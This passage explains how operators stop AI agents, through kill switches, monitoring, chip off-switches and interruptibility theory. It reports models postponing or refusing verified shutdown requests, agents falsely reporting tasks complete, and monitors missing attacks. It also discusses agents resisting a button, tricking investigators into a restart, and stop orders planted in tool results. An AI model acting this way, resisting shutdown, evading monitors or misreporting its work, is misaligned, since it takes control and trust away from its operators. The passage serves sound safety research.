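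Only then does the program halt the harness, everything the harness has started, and the second agent. It begins with the supervisor, because otherwise the supervisor will replace each copy as it dies. The second agent is the greater difficulty. If it has its own payment key, revoking the first agent's key does not affect it, and a request to cancel its work may fail. Tallam's design addresses this by tying delegated authority to its source. An agent at the end of a chain of delegation may do only what every link in the chain permits. If *C*₁ is the set of actions that the shop permits the first agent, and *C*₂ the set that the first agent passes to the second, the second agent's effective authority is

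*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂,

the actions that belong to both sets. When the shop removes refunds from *C*₁, the second agent loses them too, even if nobody can contact it. But the payment system has to check the whole chain at the moment of each payment. If it checks only when the second agent logs in, the second agent keeps its authority until the login expires.

The last step is to verify that nothing is still acting. The evidence should come from outside the agent, such as the payment company's log, the database's list of open sessions and the model provider's request log. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted the report. The stop program can also try the revoked key to confirm that the payment company rejects it.

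A quiet period after a stop is weak evidence that nothing is still running unless it lasts long enough. If something wakes the agent every 30 minutes, ten quiet minutes prove nothing. For a daily job the shop would have to wait a day, so someone has to inspect the schedule directly. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, a problem may look over because the dashboard is quiet while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. Requests that the payment company received before the stop need separate treatment.

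### Milder and stronger stops

Shutting everything down is often more than the situation requires, so operators can choose among four grades of stop, which differ in how much the agent can still do.

| Grade | What happens to the refund agent | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | It continues at a tenth of its normal speed | An alarm is probably false, but staff want time to look |
| Pause | It takes no new steps but keeps its memory and credentials | The fault is in the task or the data, and the agent will probably continue |
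| Isolate | It loses its credentials and network access, but its memory survives | Staff distrust the agent and want to examine it |
| Terminate | Its processes end, and nothing may start them again | Staff have the evidence they need, or cannot isolate the agent reliably |

Stops can also differ in scope. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The product blocks the credentials the agent needs, and the company claims that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. OpenAI chose a different scope after the Hugging Face attack, pausing its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access.

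Tallam's architecture offers a finer set of controls. One component, the reasoning plane, judges what the agent intends to do, and four others enforce the decision at the network, the identity system, the computer and the data. In place of a simple yes or no, the reasoning plane has six "interruption primitives". Suppose the refund agent is about to pay £400 for a £40 order:

- Pause holds the payment until some condition is met, such as a second check of the agent's authority.
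- Escalate sends the decision to the manager and waits for an answer.
- Narrow lets the agent continue with fewer permissions, for example without the right to pay more than £50.
- Modify changes the amount to £40 before the request goes out.
- Defer waits for a particular event, such as the warehouse confirming that the goods have come back, and reconsiders if a deadline passes first.
- Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and takes steps to offset whatever it has already done.

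The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points in the agent's work: when it forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, fills in the details of a request, commits the action, receives the result, and seals the record of what happened. The commit is the most important point for a stop because it is the last chance to block the payment without leaving anything to correct outside the system. Intervening at the plan takes fewer resources and reveals more about what the agent is trying to do, but Tallam acknowledges that most current agent software offers little opportunity to intervene there.

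None of the six primitives terminates an agent. The closest is an indefinite pause, but Tallam's definition also allows a pause to have a time limit, after which the agent resumes by itself. Automatic resumption is convenient for a routine check, but it breaks the rule that a stop stays in force until someone lifts it, so an emergency pause should have no time limit. Tallam argues that the six primitives cover every intervention such a system needs, but offers no formal proof. A trial implementation of the decision component took only microseconds per decision, but nobody has yet tested the full system against a live agent benchmark.

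The milder interventions work best close to the agent, where software can monitor its actions. *AIR* (2026) proposes placing incident detection, containment and recovery inside the agent's execution loop, the cycle in which the harness calls the model and carries out its requests. This should allow a quick response, but it depends on the loop working, so termination still needs a mechanism outside the loop.

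### How long a stop may take

Each step in the chain takes time, and agents can keep acting in the meantime. A hundred agents that each take six actions a minute take 18,000 in half an hour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. Under a rule adopted after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

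The rule is right to make a pause the default when there is doubt. But the 30 minutes are only part of the delay, because OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing the activity. An incident that used up both limits would last an hour, or 36,000 actions in the example, plus the time before the monitor detected anything and the time the pause took to reach every agent. According to Axios, OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face, so a response within an hour would have been soon enough. That estimate is the company's own and was made with hindsight. An hour could also be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

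Software could order the stop without waiting for people, and Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But false alarms make this difficult. The hundred agents take 864,000 actions a day, so a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000 would raise about nine false alarms a day, or 259 in a 30-day month. If the monitor also catches the month's one real incident, only one alarm in 260 is genuine. If every alarm shut down the whole fleet, the staff would soon look for a way to disable the trigger.

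Monitors also miss real incidents. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every trial and never caught 20 others. Testers had designed the attacks specially, so the result does not show how often a monitor would miss an ordinary mistake. OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the company's monitor can both miss problems and flag legitimate activity. That monitor can stop a conversation automatically, but it runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the stop arrives. OpenAI therefore also recommends human approval for consequential actions.

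People raise false alarms too. In the Shapira study, an owner saw two agents replying to each other endlessly, panicked and took one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends on how much a false one costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *L* the harm that an immediate stop would prevent, and *F* the cost of a false stop. Stopping at once is better than waiting for a person when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

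*L* / *F* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If only one alarm in 260 is genuine, stopping automatically at every alarm is worthwhile only if a genuine stop prevents more than 259 times the harm that a false stop causes. Pausing one refund agent for half an hour may cost a few pounds in delays, so an automatic pause could easily pass that test, but closing the whole shop probably would not. It therefore makes sense to let software order mild stops on weak evidence and leave severe ones to people, unless the possible harm is extreme. Even slowing the hundred agents to a tenth of their speed while the staff investigate would cut the 18,000 actions to 1,800.

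Good monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires.

### How often a stop fails when someone needs it

A stop mechanism may sit unused for years, and a fault in it can remain hidden until an emergency. Safety engineers therefore estimate the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the mechanism will not work at the moment someone uses it. For a single mechanism with no backup,

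PFD ≈ *λT* / 2,

where *λ* is the rate of dangerous faults that nobody notices and *T* is the time between tests. Shortly after a test the mechanism almost certainly works. The probability of a hidden fault then rises steadily to about *λT* just before the next test, so the average is half of that.

If such a fault occurs once in a million hours and the mechanism is tested every year (8,760 hours), the probability that it fails when needed is about 0.0044, or one failure in 228 demands. Testing the same mechanism every month lowers the probability to about 0.00037, or one in 2,740.

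The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that someone repairs it at once. A test of the shop's stop program might confirm that the harness halts without checking whether the payment company rejects the agent's key. Suppose the monthly test covers 90% of possible faults, and the remaining 10% are found only in a full exercise every five years. The average probability is then about 0.0025, nearly seven times the figure for a complete monthly test, and most of it comes from the faults that the monthly test misses.

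The formula also leaves out design errors. If the stop program's designers forgot the second agent, the program will fail to stop that agent every time, and repeating a test that also omits the agent will not reveal the error. A random fault rate describes parts that wear out or break, but software more often fails because someone changed it or because a situation arises that its designers did not foresee. The shop should therefore test the stop after every significant change to the system, as well as at regular intervals.

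The formula also leaves out faults that share a cause. Two separate stop mechanisms, each with the fault rate above and a yearly test, would both be out of order about 0.0026% of the time if their faults were independent. But if 5% of faults disable both at once, because both use the same login service or power supply, this rises to about 0.024%, roughly nine times as high. The emergency and the fault may also share a cause, although the formula treats them as unrelated. For example, an attacker who has taken over the shop's cloud account can both misuse the agent and disable the stop.

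The calculation also leaves out people. If the night manager fails to respond to one alarm in ten, reducing the mechanism's failure probability from 0.0044 to 0.00037 barely changes the overall probability of failure.

### Stops built into chips, and copies out of reach

All these methods require some control over the computers or services that the agent uses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stop for AI chips that have been stolen or diverted. An "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place, so the design is a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

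Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authorising body, probably through the chip's owner. The body returns a licence for that number, signed with a secret key, and the block checks the signature. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each block has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, and each operation reduces it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the essential part of the chip that it controls, such as a switch that routes data. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

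This would be a poor way to stop a runaway agent. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a network failure does not disable legitimate chips. But a chip with a fresh licence could then keep running for days after the authorising body decided to stop it. In one day, the hundred agents would take 864,000 actions. Refusing a licence would also stop everything on the chip. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work.

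The design also creates new dangers. Anyone who stole the signing keys could license any chip, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign and keeping backups in different places. A flaw in the security blocks could also prevent legitimate use.

This is still a proposal. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a quicker version that uses firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Some existing chips might be able to support it within a year, but someone with physical access to the hardware could attack it.

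A switch built into new chips would not reach older chips that lack one, and a model is a file that people can copy. Once a developer publishes a model or a thief steals it, others can run it on their own computers, and shutting down the developer's service does not affect those copies. Other organisations may still be able to limit what a copy does. For example, a payment company can close its account, and a hosting company can switch off its server. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it. That would help with copies that depend on other people's services, but not with one that runs privately on its owner's hardware. To remain able to stop every copy, a developer has to keep the model from leaving its control.

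## Interruptibility: whether an AI system learns to avoid being stopped

The stop mechanisms described so far work from outside the agent and do not need its cooperation. But they can have gaps, such as a forgotten second agent or a copy on an unknown server, and an agent that works against the stop can exploit these gaps. Designers therefore also want a system to be interruptible, meaning that people can stop it and it does not learn or act to avoid being stopped.

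An AI system can come to avoid being stopped in two ways. A system that learns by trial and error may avoid interruptions because they have lowered its scores, even if it has no information about what an interruption is. A system that can predict the results of its actions may avoid a stop it has never experienced, because it cannot finish a task once someone has switched it off. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

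### How interruptions distort learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1, which is higher because carrying matters more to the owner. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The shutdown lowers the average reward as a penalty would, although nobody intended it as one. In another setting, a robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

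Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, and to keep that change out of what the robot learns about its task. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the robot's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) selects action *a*, and π_INT(*a*) the probability that the policy imposed by the operator selects it. The robot then takes action *a* with probability

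*θI* · π_INT(*a*) + (1 − *θI*) · π(*a*).

Here *I* measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the situation or an operator's signal calls for an interruption, and *θ* is the chance that such a call takes effect. The robot is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task, so that it eventually acts as if nobody would interrupt it again.

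Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ones. Both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. If *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ the new situation and *γ* a discount on later rewards, the targets are:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action *a*′ available in the new situation
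- Sarsa: *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action *a*′ that the robot actually takes next

Going outside earns the robot nothing in itself. Once outside, it can carry in a box for a reward of 1 or return empty-handed for 0, and half the time the operator forces it to return empty-handed. Sarsa averages over what the robot actually does next, so it values going out at ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, ignoring the discount. Sorting inside earns a reward of 0.6, so the robot stays in. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the operator permits it, so it values going out at 1 and the robot goes out.

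Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. A small correction fixes Sarsa by calculating its target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced action.

The result depends on how the interruption appears in the robot's records. If the operator replaces the robot's action with "return", Q-learning's estimate for carrying does not change. But if somebody picks the robot up while it is carrying a box, the records show that carrying sometimes yields no reward, and even Q-learning's estimate falls to 0.5. A power cut has the same effect. The training program therefore has to label each stop as an interruption.

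The proof also assumes that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. An operator who always interrupts it at the same doorway prevents it from learning what is beyond. To avoid this, *θ* starts below 1 and rises towards it, so some presses of the button have no effect. The proof holds, for example, when *θ* = 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to a situation and *c* is a constant no greater than 1. With *c* = 1, the button has a one in ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit and a one in a hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for the emergency stop on a real machine.

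Safe interruptibility can also leave the owner worse off. If the rain and the recalls continue, the Q-learning robot earns 0.5 per trip when it could have earned 0.6 by sorting. Its estimate is correct for the task as the owner described it, but not for the conditions in which it works. Leaving interruptions out of the estimate makes sense if they are temporary supervision, but if they are a permanent part of the job, staying indoors may be the better policy.

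### Training episodes that someone cuts short

Training programs usually divide experience into episodes, such as a shift of carrying boxes. An episode can end because the work is done or because somebody stops it early, and the training program must score these endings differently.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each box and has seven boxes left when an operator halts the shift to update its software. If the training program records the halt as a natural end, it counts no reward after the last action, so that action's target is just *r*. The correct target is *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where the second term estimates what the robot would have earned in the rest of the shift, here about 7. The error therefore undervalues the last action by about 7. If operators tend to halt the robot when it passes their desk, it will learn to avoid the desk. Q-learning does not prevent this, because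 the error is in the target it learns from.

Throwing away the interrupted episodes doesn't solve the problem because, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, it is likely to introduce a bias. For example, if operators mostly step in when the robot is about to drop something, the remaining episodes will make the robot seem less likely to drop things than it is.

It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and mention policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, as a doubtful case. Developers commonly train language models with methods from this family, so agents built on these models may not be safely interruptible.

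Scheduled stops are another open problem. If operators halt a robot at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand. A robot that acts as if it will never be interrupted again could still be carrying a sheet of glass when the stop comes. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

A system that can predict a stop needs a reason to permit it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty can provide one. In the game, a robot considers an action worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it. The robot's objective is to benefit the human, so it gains nothing from staying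 on for its own sake.

If the human allows the action only when *U* is positive, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. The best the robot can do without waiting is max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worse, because

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The larger of *U* and 0 is never less than either of them, so its average can't be less than the average of either. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

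Suppose the online shop's refund agent is about to apply a new refund rule. The rule has an 80% chance of being right, which would gain the shop 10, and a 20% chance of being wrong, which would cost the shop 20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent waits, the manager blocks the rule whenever it is wrong, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. An agent that maximises the shop's benefit should therefore leave the manager's off switch alone.

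Managers make mistakes, though. If this one makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20*e* = 8 − 12*e*,

which beats acting only when *e* is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model, in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise. They also describe a case where deferring would be wrong: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

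The main objection is that the incentive to wait weakens as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent now puts the chance that the rule is wrong at 2%, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so waiting is better only if the manager errs less than about 4% of the time. If the agent is certain, any chance of a wrongful veto makes waiting worse. But operators most need to stop an agent that is certain and mistaken. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

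Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that when the human sometimes errs, deferring is never the best choice for a robot that has only a single best estimate of the human's preferences. For deferring to be best, the robot also needs a measure of how wrong that estimate might be.

Developers often collect preferences by asking people to choose between two answers from a model, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Someone who values both speed and caution may choose one answer on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues show that a perfectly rational person then looks error-prone, which weakens the case for deferring to them. They propose letting people say that they cannot rank the options.

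### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the human. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also considers agents with other goals. He asks whether an agent can shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. In this literature, a "preference" is a consistent pattern of choice and does not imply any feeling about being switched off.

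Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the first of Thornley's theorems. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose that continuing is worth *V*_on by the agent's own standard, stopping is worth *V*_off, and the probability of a press is *p*. The agent's prospects are then worth

(1 − *p*)*V*_on + *pV*_off.

If *V*_on is 10, *V*_off is 2 and the agent can reduce *p* from 0.3 to 0.1, the total rises from 7.6 to 9.2, so the agent does better by interfering with the button. If *V*_off were higher than *V*_on, it would do better by causing a press, and if the two were equal, it would have no reason to do either.

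The theorem doesn't require numerical values. It assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It also assumes that the agent plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

According to Benavoli and colleagues, Thornley also proves that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. An agent that can tell a good result from a slightly better one will rarely value stopping and continuing exactly equally. Another of his theorems shows that the more weight an agent gives to the distant future, the more it will give up to influence the button. The agent in the example would give up to 1.6, and a more patient one would give up more because it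 would count more future work in *V*_on.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, and still drop it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that continuing would be harmful. It can also do so if the agent gives weight to human wishes, because resisting after a request is then worse than interfering without one. This violates the assumption that interference doesn't matter in itself.

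This objection is sound but less reassuring to operators than it might seem. A request to stop works as evidence only under the conditions of the off-switch game, so it has little effect on an agent that is confident or expects people to make mistakes. Developers need to train the agent to respect human wishes and check that the training worked.

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. An urgent human warning about such a catastrophe is strong evidence that the agent should stop. When a night manager halts refunds over a few pounds, the agent has much weaker evidence and may still rank finishing the job above stopping.

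Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that training never covered. Many goals could have produced the same good behaviour in training, and they assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. Being off is a single state, while staying on leads to many others. For each goal that favours being off, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for another state gives an equally likely goal that favours staying on. If the agent could return indefinitely to any of nine other states, and discounts the future only a little, the chance that it favours shutdown is at most about one in ten.

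Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, because it has learned something about theft. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about trained models, which generalise. It is still a good reason to include many stop requests in training, which Thorstad also supports.

### Incomplete preferences

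Thornley's own proposal is to build agents that prefer one run to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent prefers collecting three coins in five steps to collecting two in five steps, but has no preference between a two-step run and a five-step run, whatever each contains.

An agent with a gap in its preferences doesn't compare a short run with a long one, so adding one coin to the long run gives it no reason to protect itself from the button. An indifferent agent would have a reason, because the extra coin would make it prefer the long run.

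Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in gridworlds, simple simulated mazes where an agent collects coins and can press a button that lengthens its run. They scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available run length. Usefulness compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

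Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents give up a lot of performance. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields a hundred. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always takes the long run for a hundred. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it collects every coin available in whichever run it chooses. They acknowledge that this measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

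Making an agent neutral about how long it runs causes more problems the more often its work involves keeping itself running. A delivery robot has to recharge its battery, and a neutral one might charge or not charge at random. The owner could have ordinary software send the robot to the charger, but this would be harder for an agent whose whole job is to keep a service running.

### Giving the stop absolute priority

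Benavoli and colleagues leave the agent's preferences complete and put the stop order above everything else. They show that the value of being off must depend on whether a person has ordered a shutdown. An agent that always values being off will try to cause a shutdown, and one that always values being on will try to prevent it. If the training data do not record whether the person wanted a stop, the agent learns whichever preference is more common in the data.

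A fixed bonus for obeying a stop fails when enough tasks remain, however large the bonus is. If the bonus is 100 and each completed refund is worth 1, an agent with two hundred refunds left gains more by ignoring the stop. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus one refund equals infinity plus two, so the agent can no longer tell good work from bad.

Their solution is to have the agent first compare how well two options comply with the person's instruction about shutdown, and consider the task only if the options tie. No number of refunds can then outweigh a shutdown instruction, and the agent can still distinguish between tasks when nobody has told it to stop.

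Uncertainty is the main difficulty, as Benavoli and colleagues recognise for other rules of this kind. A robot that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might never drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They argue that a stop order is clearer and its consequences easier to model, if something else can take over, such as a pilot when an autopilot switches off.

But the same problem seems to return in any long task. If checking the stop channel once more makes the agent even slightly more likely to obey a future order, strict priority favours checking over any amount of work. In practice, designers would need to ignore differences below some threshold, and the priority would no longer be absolute. Absolute priority also makes a forged order more powerful, so its safety depends on how reliably the system checks who sent the order.

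### Shutdown as the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI system the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system is supposed to be unable to bring about its own shutdown unless it is more capable than its developers intended, so it should normally do the useful work.

Conitzer places the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what software can reach. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it, and a simple off button lies just outside the inner one. For example, developers worried about unrestricted web access can create a web page that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. The system does its work unless it is dangerously capable, in which case it reaches the button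 and switches itself off.

Conitzer states what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety:

- For every dangerous ability, a lesser version of it is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system at that lesser level before building a stronger one.
- The system really does escape and press the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer acknowledges that these are strong assumptions. Developers might not anticipate a dangerous ability, or a new system might turn out to be much more capable than the last.

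The main objection is that a system with this goal might pursue it in harmful ways. Conitzer does not want an AI to shut itself down by blowing up the world, or to create other AIs first to make sure the shutdown succeeds. A less dramatic danger is that a system that can't reach the button could misbehave so that its operators switch it off. The weak inner sandbox is meant to make such behavior unnecessary by giving the system an easier way to shut down. This helps only if the easier way is available before the system can do harm.

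After a shutdown, developers may be tempted to turn the system back on and make the button harder to reach. Conitzer notes that doing so immediately would make the safeguard pointless, though restarting might be reasonable if a study of the event gave good reason to.

### If the system expects to run again

Many real stops are temporary, although shutdown theory often treats them as permanent. In Thornley's problem, the prospect of a restart reduces the agent's incentive to resist. Suppose again that continuing is worth 10 and a permanent stop 2. If the agent puts the chance of a restart at 90%, and the delay would reduce the value of continuing to 9, stopping is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. Reducing the probability of a button press from 0.3 to 0.1 then gains the agent 0.34, compared with 1.6 if the stop is permanent. Some incentive remains, and it would be stronger for an urgent task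 because a delay would lose more value.

The benefit also depends on whether the operators plan to change the agent's goal before restarting it. If they do, restarting may be little better than staying off, judged by the agent's current goal. Operators often make this kind of correction after a justified stop.

An agent that expects to be restarted may lose little by stopping, but it may also have a lot to gain from influencing the decision to run it again, for example through the notes and results it leaves for investigators. Conitzer mentions work that a sandboxed AI has designed to trick people into reactivating it outside the sandbox. Investigators should therefore rely on records that the agent could not alter.

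Some of the proposed designs also work differently when stops are temporary. An agent that compares only runs of equal length has no preference between finishing and being stopped permanently. But a run with a pause may be exactly as long as one without, so the agent can compare the two and may prefer to avoid the pause. A system whose main goal is to be off might instead try to make a restart impossible, for instance by deleting its own checkpoints, because a restart would defeat that goal.

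Operators could encourage cooperation by promising to restart an agent, but they can't honestly promise this before they know why they had to stop it. They can promise to keep a checkpoint and review the decision.

### How current models respond to a stop request

In contrived tests, some models have resisted being shut down, although Thorstad reports that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) study how models respond to stop requests during more ordinary work.

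They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off partway through, insert a request to stop and ask a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or have the harness check whether the request carries the trusted operator's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

The recordings come from three collections, with fifty tasks or sessions from each: SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands; and SWE-chat, which contains conversations between developers and coding agents. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models with six different requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

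The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on the SWE-chat sessions and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. In separate runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and the named operator, so the stop request arrived as plain text. They also hid stop requests in files and database results that the agent read while working. No operator had sent these, so the right response was to ignore them. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

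| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped at a planted request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The figures without a signature check are hard to interpret as resistance. Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned requests, but it complied with every request when it could check the signature and stopped for only one planted request, which is consistent with reasonable suspicion of unsigned orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed the operator, but it also stopped for most of the planted requests, so anyone who could add text to its input could halt its work. With only 32 planted requests per model, small differences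 in the last column mean little.

Models did not always comply after a signature check. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses (roughly 180 of 21,000 tests) came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished repair was still "unsubmitted".

The wording of the request also mattered. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop now. On Terminal-Bench 2 without the signature check, non-compliance was 31.1% when the order to stop followed a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget, and 3.1% when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt. In some responses, the agent treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

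Another AI model sorted the reasons the models gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench 2, the models called the request suspicious in 38.6% of non-compliant responses and gave the task priority in 22.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, they said the work was nearly finished in 14.4% of non-compliant responses. Non-compliance on that benchmark also rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. Training that rewards finishing tasks might produce this pattern, but the experiment can't establish that it does. The reasons the models gave also may not be what caused their responses.

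Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The SWE-chat tests scored 0.788 on average, close to the 0.807 for a set of genuine transcripts, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat tests therefore seem fairly realistic, but the tested models may still have recognised them.

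ShutdownMod measures only how an agent responds to a stop request it has already received. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The experiment also blocks any further task commands, so it does not show whether a process really ended, or whether a paused agent would wait for permission to continue. All the tasks involve software, and the goals come from the instructions, so the results are little evidence of how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training.

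Even the low rates matter to someone who runs many agents. If each of a hundred agents has a 0.3% chance of ignoring a stop request, and the chances are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least one keeps working. At a rate of 11.7%, about twelve would keep working. An operator can reasonably begin by asking agents to stop, because most will and some will leave their work in better order, but the operator still needs an external way to stop the rest.

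## Fallback: keeping essential services going during a shutdown

An operator who can stop every agent may still decide not to, because too much depends on the agents. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that shutting off a data centre also stops everything else running there, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He said that if the company is not liable for the damage from leaving an agent running, shutting off the data centre may never be rational.

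The test for automatic stops shows how much the cost of stopping matters. With *L* again the harm prevented and *F* the cost of a false stop, the probability *p* that the alarm is genuine must satisfy

*p* > *F* / (*L* + *F*).

If a stop would prevent £1 million of harm and a mistaken stop would cost the same, the operator should stop only when the alarm is more likely than not to be genuine. If a fallback can do the essential work during the stop, so that a mistake costs only £50,000, the operator should stop when the probability that the alarm is genuine exceeds about 5%. Making stops cheaper does not solve Vermeer's problem, though, because a company that pays for *F* but not for *L* loses money by stopping, however small *F* is.

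A fallback does the essential work while a system is stopped, and it usually does less than the system it replaces. Graceful degradation means deciding in advance which functions to give up so that the essential ones continue. Suppose the online pharmacy has an agent check 6,000 prescriptions a day against each patient's other medicines. If someone stops the agent, the pharmacy could keep checking urgent prescriptions, such as those for insulin, and delay the rest.

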